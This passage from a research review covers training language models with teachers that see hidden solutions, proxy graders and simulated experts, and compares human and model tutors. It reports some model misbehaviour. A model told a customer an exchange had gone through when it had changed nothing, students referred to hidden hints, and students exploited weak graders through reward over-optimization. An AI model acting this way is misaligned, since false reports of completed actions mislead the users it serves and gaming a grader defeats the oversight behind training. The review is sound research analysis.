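where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, o_t is the problem plus everything the student has written so far, and z is again the teacher's privileged information. Training minimizes the average over all positions in the student's answers. If the student gives "add" a probability of 80% and "multiply" 20%, while the teacher has them the other way round, the divergence is 0.83. Training then makes "add" less likely at that point and "multiply" more likely.

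This teacher doesn't simulate a human one, because no person could supply a probability for every possible next word. But the method raises the question of how much a student can learn by imitating someone who already knows the answer, and that question also applies when people train students by demonstration.

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, with the solution added to its prompt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the solution helps. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from unfinished parts of its own failed answers, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt, 37% without it and 32% with an unrelated solution. On parts of answers that were already on track, the solution added only 4 percentage points. The solution therefore gives the teacher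 a large advantage where the student needs help, but the teacher's probabilities there depend on information the student doesn't have.

### Two doors

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle. Two doors are equally likely to be the right one. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. The student can listen first, which reveals the right door but subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The teacher already knows the right door and opens it immediately.

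The student's best strategy is to listen and then open the correct door, which earns 0.9. The teacher, which has seen the solution, never listens. It opens each door half the time, and the student can't see why it chooses one or the other. A student that imitates the teacher as closely as possible therefore opens a door at random and earns 0.5.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named this problem the imitation gap. They proved that a student trained to imitate such a teacher learns the average of what the teacher would do:

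π_S(a | o) = Σ_z P(z | o) · π_T(a | o, z)

Here a is an action, and P(z | o) is the probability of each hidden fact given what the student can see. The result assumes the usual imitation loss, which corresponds to the forward divergence D(π_T ‖ π_S). Reversing the divergence doesn't help much in this puzzle. If the teacher assigns 98% probability to the right door and 1% to each of the other two options, the student that minimizes the reverse divergence still listens only about 5% of the time.

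The gap can exist even when the student has no way to find out which door is correct. In a second version by Li and colleagues, the student can't listen, and the left door pays 2 when it is correct, while the right door pays only 1 when it is correct. Imitation still produces a random choice, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would average 1. The teacher's choices show which door was correct each time but not how much it paid.

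Learning from rewards could correct this, but Weihs and colleagues show that it may come too late. In one example, opening a door with a long code always gives a reward of 1. Of three unlocked doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others lose the student 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A student that imitates the teacher picks an unlocked door at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. If it then starts learning from rewards, it has to stop doing this and find the correct code by chance. In their remedy, the student imitates the teacher only where a second network, with the same view as the student, can predict the teacher's action, and learns from rewards elsewhere.

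*PAST* (2026) gives an example closer to how language models write. The student must produce a string of identical binary digits, but before training it chooses each digit at random. The teacher sees a hidden digit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. To the student, the hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position, so the teacher's choices average out to equal odds of each. The student already chooses with those odds, so training changes nothing. With ten digits, the student succeeds 0.2% of the time, even though it could succeed every time by repeating its own first digit.

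A mathematics problem determines its own answer, so a student could in principle work out everything in the teacher's solution, though not before writing the first line. A customer's order, by contrast, is hidden until the student looks it up. In both situations, the student needs steps that a teacher with the solution can skip, such as trying a simple case or checking a result. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that this type of training can suppress checking and self-correction in models that reason at length.

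### Imitating a model that had to find things out

The privileged information can come from a stronger model's actions instead of an answer key. Companies often show the actions of their best models but hide the reasoning, so Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested whether a small model could learn from the actions alone. They collected successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, at planning trips and serving a retailer's customers. The teacher's hint was a list of DeepSeek's actions, a list of the functions DeepSeek called that omitted the inputs, or a summary written by the small model.

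The teacher and student share one set of parameters, and only the teacher's prompt contains the hint. In the first of two training methods, π-Distill, the teacher writes the attempts. The objective is αJ_T + (1 − α)J_S, where

J_T = E[ R(y) ] − β · D(π_T ‖ π_S)

J_S = E[ R(y) · π_S(y) / π_T(y) ] − β · D(π_T ‖ π_S)

and both averages are over attempts y by the teacher. R is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. J_T trains the teacher to succeed but penalizes it for doing things the student would be unlikely to do. J_S trains the student on the teacher's attempts, with the fraction correcting for the fact that the student didn't write them.

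The second method is on-policy self-distillation with a reward. The student writes the attempts, and the objective is

J = E[ R(y) ] − β · D(π_S ‖ π_T)

The penalty in J_T narrows the imitation gap from the teacher's side. Li and colleagues similarly pull their teacher back when the student can't follow it. Giving less credit for answers reached with a hint wouldn't work in the second method, because the student never sees a hint.

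The table gives the success rates, in percent, of Qwen3-8B working without hints on new tasks.

| Training | Travel planning | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Rewards only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Copying DeepSeek's reasoning and actions, then rewards | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, best α | 44.1 | 31.1 |

π-Distill did better than the method that had access to DeepSeek's reasoning, and in travel planning it almost matched DeepSeek itself, which scored 45%. In customer service, DeepSeek was still far ahead at 51.3%. The scores come from each run's best checkpoints, and π-Distill had more settings to choose from than the baselines. This could explain the 2-point advantage in customer service, but probably not the 12 points in travel planning.

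These results look better than the two-door puzzle would suggest. One reason may be that DeepSeek made its attempts without privileged information, so they include steps such as looking up the customer's account. In the puzzle, this would be like giving the teacher a recording of someone who listened before opening a door. If that is right, a record of a human expert working through an unfamiliar case could be more useful for training than a polished solution by someone who knew the answer. The researchers still needed a verifier to select successful attempts.

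For π-Distill, final performance tended to be lower when the hint initially moved the teacher's probabilities further from the student's, as the imitation gap would predict. For on-policy self-distillation, the amount of information in the hint mattered more. However, the most detailed hint, which also moved the teacher's probabilities the furthest, gave Qwen3-8B its worst customer-service result with this method.

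#### References to the hidden hint

Penaloza and colleagues also searched the attempts for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". For all three types of hint, the share of training attempts containing these words grew during training. Penalizing the words reduced the share somewhat and made no noticeable difference to performance.

This is probably less worrying than it sounds, since the teacher wrote those attempts with a hint in its prompt. When Qwen3-8B worked without a hint, the share didn't rise meaningfully over 300 training steps. But a keyword search can't detect a student that never mentions a hint but acts on a fact it hasn't looked up.

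### Hints that help only while they are visible

Testing every possible hint with a full training run takes a lot of compute. A test that takes less is to put the hint in the model's own prompt and measure how much its success rate rises. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of this prompt test with those of actual training, using 16 types of hint, three student models and three sets of tasks.

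The table shows gains in percentage points for one student, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The hints came from successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. "Observations" are the text the simulator returns after each action. The student trained by self-distillation without rewards. The two gains come from different tasks.

| Hint | Gain with the hint visible | Gain after training, no hint |
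|---|---|---|
| Actions | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| Actions and reasoning | 9.5 | 43.1 |
| Actions and observations | 7.5 | 45.1 |
| All three | 3.4 | 44.0 |

The list of actions looked by far the most useful while it was visible but trained the student worst. Models given such a list copied from it, and 71–89% of their actions, depending on the student, appeared in it word for word. Copying works only when the list is in the prompt.

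The test can also underestimate a hint's value. With the two hints that included observations, models began 52–97% of attempts with the last action in the example, depending on the model and the hint. One model, asked to put a pepper shaker on a countertop, tried to put it down before picking it up. These mistakes lowered the gain with the hint visible, but the student in training doesn't make them because it writes its own attempts without seeing the hint.

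In customer service, one hint made Qwen3-4B-Thinking behave much like the teacher in the two-door puzzle. When the hint included GLM-5.2's reasoning along with its actions and observations, the model used no tools in 33% of conversations. In one, it quoted prices from the hint and told the customer that an exchange had gone through, although it hadn't changed anything. Self-distillation with this hint lowered the model's success rate from 62.6% to 51.5%. The skipped steps may not be the main cause, though. Removing the reasoning from the hint almost eliminated them, but training with that hint lowered the success rate even more, to 46.9%.

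Zou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate copying from learning. They changed the household tasks so that finishing one revealed a passcode, and the score depended only on whether the model submitted the right code. Given only the passcode as a hint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 98.1% of the time, but training on that hint did not improve the model. Replacing the correct code in a full example with a wrong one changed the score by 25 points when the hint was visible, but hardly affected training. Replacing the example with one from a different task, while keeping the correct code, nearly halved the score after training.

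This is strong evidence that success with a hint in view can be almost unrelated to what a student learns from the hint. But the test is still useful in some settings. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the gain with the hint visible was closely correlated with the result of training for all three students (0.81 to 0.96).

A further control measured how much of the benefit was specific to the task. Self-distillation on the original household tasks raised the Instruct model's success rate from 10.4% to 87.9% when each task's hint was an example of that task. When the hints were examples of other household tasks, the rate rose to 34.8%, about a third of that gain. Some of the benefit therefore came from general habits, such as how to operate the simulator. Examples from customer service or AppWorld lowered the rate to 5.4%.

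Zou and colleagues propose a different way to choose hints. A model first marks the steps where the student went wrong. The researchers then measure whether the hint makes the student's tokens less likely at those steps than at the same point in its other attempts at the task. This measure was positively correlated with training results for all nine combinations of student and task set, though one correlation was only 0.10. The result fits the earlier finding that a teacher has to locate the mistake. A hint doesn't help with that if it leads the teacher to disagree with everything the student writes.

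Adding rewards to self-distillation also helped. With a full example as the hint, the combination reached 95.1% in the household simulator, compared with 85.0% for rewards alone. Its advantage over rewards alone was about 7 points in customer service and 1 point on AppWorld. In the simulator, most of the benefit came early, and performance leveled off or declined after one pass through the tasks.

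### Giving the teacher half the solution

In one of their experiments, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better from teachers whose view was closer to their own. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, applies a similar idea to written solutions. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied self-revision.) The method, anchored residual guidance, uses two teachers, both copies of the student. One sees roughly the first half of the solution without the final answer, and the other sees all of it. The student's target q is

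log q = log q_half + λ · (log q_full − log q_half) − C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The half-informed teacher is the anchor, and λ determines how much of the difference between the two teachers to add. At λ = 0 the student imitates the half-informed teacher, and at λ = 1 the fully informed one. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teachers give the first of them 10% and 90%. With λ = 0.6, the target is 61%. The full solution still shifts the student towards that token, but less abruptly.

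Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method and tested it without a solution in its prompt. The averages cover seven tests in mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Copying written solutions | 62.4 |
| Half-informed teacher | 65.2 |
| Fully informed teacher | 67.9 |
| Anchored residual guidance | 70.3 |

The fully informed teacher beat the half-informed one, so the second half of the solution was useful despite the imitation gap. Combining the two teachers added another 2.3 points. The new method led on every test, but only narrowly on some, including AMC23, where 2.5 points is probably one problem out of 40.

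The choice of λ may also have inflated the method's scores. Its results on the two mathematics tests, 74.6 on MATH-500 and 57.5 on AMC23, match the best results from a comparison of five values of λ, each at a different value. With the default of 0.6, the MATH-500 score in that comparison was 71.6, barely above the 71.0 for the fully informed teacher. Using 71.6 would reduce the method's average advantage to 1.9 points.

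There is more direct evidence that the method reduces shortcuts, such as appealing to a "reference solution" that isn't in the prompt. Zhang counted 18 such shortcuts at the end of training, compared with 23 for imitation of the fully informed teacher. A difference of five could easily be chance, but the method also averaged fewer over 21 checkpoints, 7.5 compared with 13.0. Zhang's students did sometimes refer to hidden information when working alone, unlike those that Penaloza and colleagues tested. Rewards could explain the difference, since Zhang's students learned only by imitation.

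The new method's lead was also largest on long answers, at 7.2 points for those of 768 to 1,024 tokens. Zhang attributes this to the fully informed teacher drifting away from what the student has written. But that teacher also struggled to solve these problems itself, even with the complete solution in its prompt. It succeeded at least once in four tries on 90% of problems with the shortest solutions, but on only 9% of those with solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens. It may have been running out of space or losing track of a long text, and a student would learn little from such a teacher even without an imitation gap.

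## Strong models as stand-ins for scarce human experts

Ye and Benton tested simulated experts on short stories and research plans, which have no answer key, so the experts had to rely on their own judgment. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was the student and wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the student and Claude Opus 4.5 the expert. The student read real proposals for AI safety projects and planned the best first experiment for each, which one person had to be able to finish in about a week. Both experts gave scores from 0 to 100.

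### Performance gap recovered

The main measure in these experiments is

performance gap recovered = (method − start) / (best − start)

where "start" is the untrained student's score, "best" is its score after training directly on the expert's scores, and "method" is its score after training with a cheaper method. If a student starts at 40, reaches 80 with unlimited expert scores and reaches 60 with the cheaper method, that method recovers 50% of the gap.

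The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied weak supervisors training stronger models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the starting point in that setting is the weak supervisor's performance rather than the untrained student's. The same percentage can therefore mean different things in different papers.

The same percentage of the gap recovered can also represent different gains within one paper. Direct training on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap is worth about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

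The upper end of the gap is partly a judgment call. With too much training, the students' outputs became nearly alike, a problem called mode collapse, so Ye and Benton stopped the training by hand and used the score at that point as the maximum. For stories, that was a gain of 39 points. If they had stopped at 45, a method that now recovers 80% of the gap would recover 69%. Having to stop by hand also suggests that the simulated expert's score wasn't a complete measure of quality. The simulated expert scores each story separately, so its scores don't reflect repetition across stories that a human expert would notice.

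### Training against a cheaper grader

A cheaper grader, which Ye and Benton call a proxy reward model, scores most of the student's work. In each setting, this grader was a copy of the student model.

The danger is over-optimization, which begins when the student exploits the proxy's mistakes, so that the proxy's score keeps rising in training while the expert's score falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labelers, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully. Ye and Benton's strong experts and weak proxies follow the same pattern. But a larger language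 model may not differ from a smaller one in the same ways a person does.

In the version that changes only the proxy's instructions, training runs in a loop:

1. The student trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
2. The expert scores about 100 new pieces. If its average score hasn't dropped significantly, training continues.
3. If the score has dropped, the expert reviews a fresh batch of the student's work.
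4. The researchers use these reviews to write better instructions for the proxy, and training resumes.

The new instructions contain either examples of the expert's reviews or a scoring guide, which the expert model writes after comparing its own reviews of ten pieces with the proxy's. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 candidate sets of instructions at each update, tested how well the proxy agreed with the expert under each set on 800 stories, and averaged the scores from the best three. Most of the expert's reviews were therefore used to choose between proxies and check for over-optimization, and very few to teach the proxy.

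In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy, changing its parameters so that it learned to write the expert's assessments and scores itself. These proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

### How much of the gap each method recovered

The table gives the share of the gap recovered, in percent.

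| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8 | 39 |
| Better instructions for the student, no training | 0 | 25 |
| Proxy with scoring guides | up to 35 | about 35 |
| Proxy with reviewed examples for each task | about 35 | no improvement |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewest reviews | about 80 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, most reviews | 100 | 100 |

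Updating the proxy's instructions helped with stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first update. For research plans, scoring guides did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale.

Fine-tuning worked much better but required more reviews. The smallest version started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update, for both stories and research plans. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 for stories, and started with 6,000 and added 3,000 for research plans. The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of reviews made it agree less with the expert.

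The timing of the reviews also matters. Ye and Benton used proxies from different stages of the story experiment to each train a new student from scratch. A proxy that had learned only from reviews of the untrained student's stories didn't recover the full gap. Proxies from the next two stages did, because they had also learned from reviews of a partly trained student's stories. An organization that could consult human experts only for the first month of a project would probably get less out of them than one that could consult them again as the student changed.

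### Written feedback and scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. The student over-optimized against this proxy within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained with only the expert's written comments did as well as one trained with both comments and scores, and recovered about 80% of the gap.

They conclude that full written feedback makes a proxy more robust. The comparison supports this, but the proxy trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment before giving a score. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning about each story at grading time, which a proxy could do without seeing the expert's comments. Testing a proxy that writes its own assessment but learns only from the expert's scores would help separate the two effects.

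To predict how useful a proxy would be, Ye and Benton measured how closely its preferences matched the expert's among stories written for the same prompt. The reasoning is that training makes a story more likely in proportion to its advantage A_proxy, which is how far the proxy's score for it lies above the average for that prompt. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is then roughly

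Δ ≈ η · E[ R_expert · A_proxy ]

where R_expert is the expert's score and η is the size of the step. Suppose a student writes two stories. The proxy gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the expert scores them 60 and 50. The average product is (60 − 50)/2 = 5, so training should raise the expert's score. If the expert had scored them the other way round, training should lower it.

This estimate works as a rough guide for choosing between similar proxies, but it was usually too optimistic and often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that problems such as incoherence or excessive length can make the score collapse suddenly. The estimate also takes around 1,000 expert reviews to measure cleanly, which is a lot just to decide whether a proxy is worth using.

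### The cost in expert hours

The 50-fold saving is measured against a number of reviews that no group of experts could provide. The table converts the story experiment into working time, assuming 30 minutes to read a piece, write a detailed assessment and score it. The fine-tuning totals are based on three updates, which matches the savings Ye and Benton report.

| Method | Expert reviews | Hours | Gap recovered |
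|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on expert scores | about 150,000 | 75,000 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned proxy, most reviews | about 50,000 | 25,000 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewest reviews | about 7,500 | 3,750 | about 80% |
| Proxy with scoring guides | about 3,000 | 1,500 | up to 35% |

The 1,500 hours in the last row are about nine months of full-time work for one person. For research plans, the fine-tuned proxy that needs the fewest reviews still requires 3,000 before the student's training begins, so an organization would need those 1,500 hours from people qualified to judge AI safety experiments. A large AI company may be able to afford that, but it isn't a small amount of supervision.

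Thirty minutes seems reasonable for a research plan. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), experts had 45 minutes to compare two plans of up to 750 words each. Stories might take less time.

Several experts could share the work, but their disagreements would add variation to the scores. Even a single person gets tired and is less consistent than Claude. If human scores for the same piece varied three times as much as the simulated expert's, averaging out that variation would take nine times as many reviews. Each check for over-optimization would then need far more than 100 reviews, or it would miss a drop in scores more often.

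But a person's longer memory could make each review more useful. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote its scoring guides from ten examples at a time. An editor who had read hundreds of the student's stories might notice that the proxy rewards a particular trick.

### Whose taste the student learns

The same Claude model reviews the student's work during training and grades it at the end. Ye and Benton had no human readers to check whether the stories or plans had improved. They also supplied some of the expert's taste themselves by telling the model to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

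The student may share the expert's tastes from the start, which would make those tastes easier to learn. In the research-plan experiment, Anthropic had trained the student, the proxy and the expert. The proxy, Haiku, recovered 39% of the gap with no feedback from the expert, compared with 8% when Qwen3-8B graded for Claude. Ye and Benton point out that Haiku is the stronger model. That could fully explain the difference, but shared taste could also contribute. A human expert is unlikely to agree that well with a small model by default.

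Other studies have found that models' preferences differ from people's, particularly when they compare human and AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers' ratings of stories by people and by AI differed significantly on only two of eleven aspects of creativity. A model judge's ratings differed significantly on all eleven and strongly favored the AI stories, although it wasn't told who had written them. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias in literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, while the model judge put them far below those by GPT-5.2. If a student model is trained to score well with such a judge, its writing could move further from what people like as its score rises.

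*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested research judgment more directly, by measuring whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (the expert and the student in the research-plan experiment), did clearly better than chance.

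This is a serious problem for using Opus 4.5 in place of a human researcher, but it doesn't make the model's scores worthless. All the proposals in *TASTE* came from one pipeline that had already selected the best of many drafts, so they may have differed more subtly than Haiku's plans before and after training. It is easier to notice that a plan names no dataset than to choose between two sensible research questions. The benchmark also has only 92 pairs, and one researcher's preferences decided the correct answer for 38 of them.

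Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of choices, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 77% figure applies only to pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers spent an average of about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The low agreement suggests that the simplification Ye and Benton acknowledge is a large one, since human experts may not share a single standard that a proxy could learn.

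Models sometimes compare well with experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. However, the test had only ten pairs of reports, and the model's rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%.

### Ranking methods and measuring gains

A simulated expert whose preferences differ from those of real experts can still help identify which training method works best. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlpacaFarm* by running the same experiments with simulated and real crowdworkers. The annotators compared pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the student, LLaMA 7B, learned from their choices. To imitate the differences between people, the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random during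 training. Simulated choices cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones.

The two versions ranked eleven systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). Some systems, such as GPT-4 and the untrained LLaMA, were so far apart that almost any judge would have ordered them correctly. But the correlation was still 0.94 when only the systems that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves were included.

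The sizes of the gains matched less well. The table shows how much each of four methods changed the share of the student's answers that annotators preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the student before it learned from feedback.

| Method | Simulated annotators | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | +10.1 | +10.8 |
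| Choosing the best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Training on the best of many answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Training on the preferred answer in each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. But if PPO's gain is treated as the full performance gap, training on the best of many answers recovers 51% of the gap with simulated annotators and only 13% with people. These shares are imprecise, because each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, but they show how a simulation can rank methods correctly and still give a misleading figure for the share of the gap recovered.

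This suggests that the advantage Ye and Benton found for fine-tuning over changing the proxy's instructions has a good chance of holding with human experts, since it is large and appears in both settings. The figures of 80% and "20 times fewer samples" are much less likely to hold. Smaller differences between methods may not reappear even if the same experiment is repeated, because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed.

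*AlpacaFarm* also shows why a consistent expert can be misleading. When Dubois and colleagues trained students on preferences from people or from the varied pool of simulated annotators, the students' results improved and then got worse from over-optimization. The decline never appeared with a single GPT-4 annotator, which was much more consistent than people. A researcher using only GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Ye and Benton observed over-optimization, probably because their proxies were much weaker than the expert. But their expert is also one model with one set of instructions, so with human experts the decline might come sooner and the proxy might need more frequent updates.

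The varied annotators were better than the single GPT-4 annotator for studying methods, but worse for training a student that people would like. PPO with the varied annotators raised the student's score by 10 points in the simulation. However, people preferred the answers of a student trained this way 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the student before this training. A student trained on the single GPT-4 annotator reached 50%, and one trained on human preferences reached 55%.

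### Feedback or a stronger source

A gain from a simulated expert may also have little to do with the expert's feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe in which a student first copies answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's preferences between answers. GPT-4 also compared the students' answers with an older model's, and for most students the second step raised the share it preferred by more than 10 percentage points. But students that only copied GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the original answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

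GPT-4 was also the final judge, which should have favored the students trained on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit credited to feedback came from using a critic stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations.

Ye and Benton's experts are also much stronger than their students, so it would be useful to have Claude Opus 4.1 write several thousand stories and train Qwen3-8B to copy them. If that also recovered 80% of the gap, their experiment would be weaker evidence for the value of feedback. Copying doesn't always work, though. When Goel and colleagues trained a small model on reference research plans, the share of grading criteria it met fell from 12% to 3%. Those references were somewhat vague summaries of published papers, so better ones might have helped more.

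Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. A model can write a good answer about as easily as it can compare two, but people usually find comparing much easier. An expert who needs half an hour to review a research plan might need a day to write one. Experiments with simulated experts could therefore underestimate the value of human experts' feedback relative to their demonstrations.

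### A check with human experts

Goel and colleagues trained a student on a model's grades and then asked people whether the work had improved. They used models to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The student, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Only the grader saw the criteria, so it had something close to an answer key, unlike Ye and Benton's experts.

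Afterwards, 25 machine learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals that the student had written before and after training. They preferred the trained student's plan in 70% of comparisons, so people saw an improvement too, though a modest one. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

The experts also noticed a side effect of training, rating the student's plans as more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer in 44%. During training, the student's own grader had scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had scored them as less and less efficient. The experts later confirmed the flaw that Sonnet 4 had detected. Sonnet 4's scores also showed over-optimization after about 120 steps, as the plans filled with superfluous detail, and Goel and colleagues used the student from step 100.

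A jury of three leading models agreed with the human majority on individual pairs of plans only somewhat more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such judgments can still be broadly right when averaged over many plans, but the jury's verdict on a single plan would often differ from that of a group of experts.

The human comparison took 225 hours of expert time, less than a sixth of the 1,500 hours needed for 3,000 half-hour reviews. A check of similar size on Ye and Benton's stories or plans would show whether people also prefer the work that Claude scored much higher.

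## People and models compared as teachers

A simulated teacher can differ from the person it replaces in what it knows, how readily it steps in and how much of the solution it gives away. Any of these differences can make an experiment overestimate or underestimate how much a person would help. A few studies have put people and models in the same role, and their results give some idea of how large the differences are.

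### When to step in

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies when teachers choose to help. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first attempts a problem alone and writes out its reasoning. The teacher has the correct solution and reads this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it can wait or send the student a message, but only one per problem. The student then drops everything it wrote after that point and continues from the message. In a second version, the teacher reads the whole attempt and learns whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in, and where.

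Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2) taught the student on 1,500 problems in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Fifty people from an online recruitment platform also acted as teachers, 25 in each version. Each person got six brain teasers from a set of 30, with the same solutions and student reasoning that the models saw. The table compares people and models on those 30 teasers. Its second row is calculated from the published counts.

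| | People, verdict hidden | Models, verdict hidden | People, verdict known | Models, verdict known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped in, all attempts | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Stepped in, student's answer wrong | 83% | almost 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Stepped in, student's answer right | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% of the way | 24% | 63% | 57% |

Across all the problems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote their message before they had read 100 characters of the student's reasoning. When Teo and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the reasoning in pieces of 300 characters, it again wrote its message after the first piece.

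In one teaser, BEETROOT gradually turns into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" after seeing only the student's opening words. In another teaser, a human teacher waited until the student made a mistake about the letters in "brink", then wrote, "Brink contains an i. Try again".

Telling GPT-5.2 to step in only if truly necessary made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often, on 37% of the mathematics problems and on only 13% of those the student was going to get right.

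The experimental set-up may explain part of the difference between people and models. The models answered a yes-or-no question after every piece of text, whereas people could keep pressing a key to read on and had to stop and type to help. Typing takes some effort for a paid participant but none for a model. A busy expert has the same reason to stay silent, so this difference would probably also exist in real oversight.

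Models that knew which answers were correct didn't comment on them, but people with the same knowledge still commented on 40% of them. A third of those comments were praise or confirmation, and others pointed out a flawed step behind a correct answer. If every message counts as an objection, people who didn't know which answers were correct had a detection rate of about 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.37 in the earlier overseer formula. The false-alarm rate comes from only six teasers.

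In most of the experiments described earlier, the teacher had to respond to every wrong answer. These people let 11–17% of wrong attempts pass even with the solution in front of them, so a teacher that always responds overstates how often people would help. If a simulated teacher can choose when to respond but steps in almost everywhere, most of its messages to a strong student will be about work that was fine, and it may look worse than a more patient person.

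#### What the messages did to the answers

Teo and colleagues report changes in the student's accuracy only for messages written by models. When the teacher didn't know the verdict, 25.5% of messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of 0.20 per message. The net gain was 0.30 when the teacher knew the verdict, and only 1.2% of messages made a right answer wrong.

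The advantage of knowing the verdict is smaller than these figures suggest. Teachers that knew it stepped in on 54% of the problems, almost always where the student had failed and so could gain from help. Teachers that didn't know it stepped in on 90%. Averaged over all problems, the net gain is about 0.16 with the verdict and 0.18 without it. This assumes that the 23% of informed interventions the researchers excluded, mostly because they couldn't locate the teacher's chosen point in the text, would have helped as much as the rest. So knowing the verdict prevented harm and saved many messages, but it doesn't seem to have raised the student's final score.

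The game also lacks a retry baseline. The student rewrites the rest of its reasoning after the message, and some answers would have changed from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong, if it had continued from the same point without a message.

### How much to give away

Models also revealed more of the solution than people did. Teo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort all the messages about the 30 teasers by how much of the solution they contained. With the verdict hidden, 14.2% of the models' messages gave the full solution, compared with 5.4% of people's. With the verdict known, the figures were 10.2% and 6.7%.

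The difference is much larger if one also counts messages that gave only the answer, nearly the whole solution or its key idea. With full solutions included, these made up about 96% of the models' messages in both versions of the game. For people, the share was 68% when the verdict was hidden and 45% when they knew it. People more often just said that an approach was wrong, or suggested looking at the problem in another way. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites a related finding by Kucheria and colleagues that model tutors more often put several kinds of help into one reply, while human tutors tend to make one focused point.

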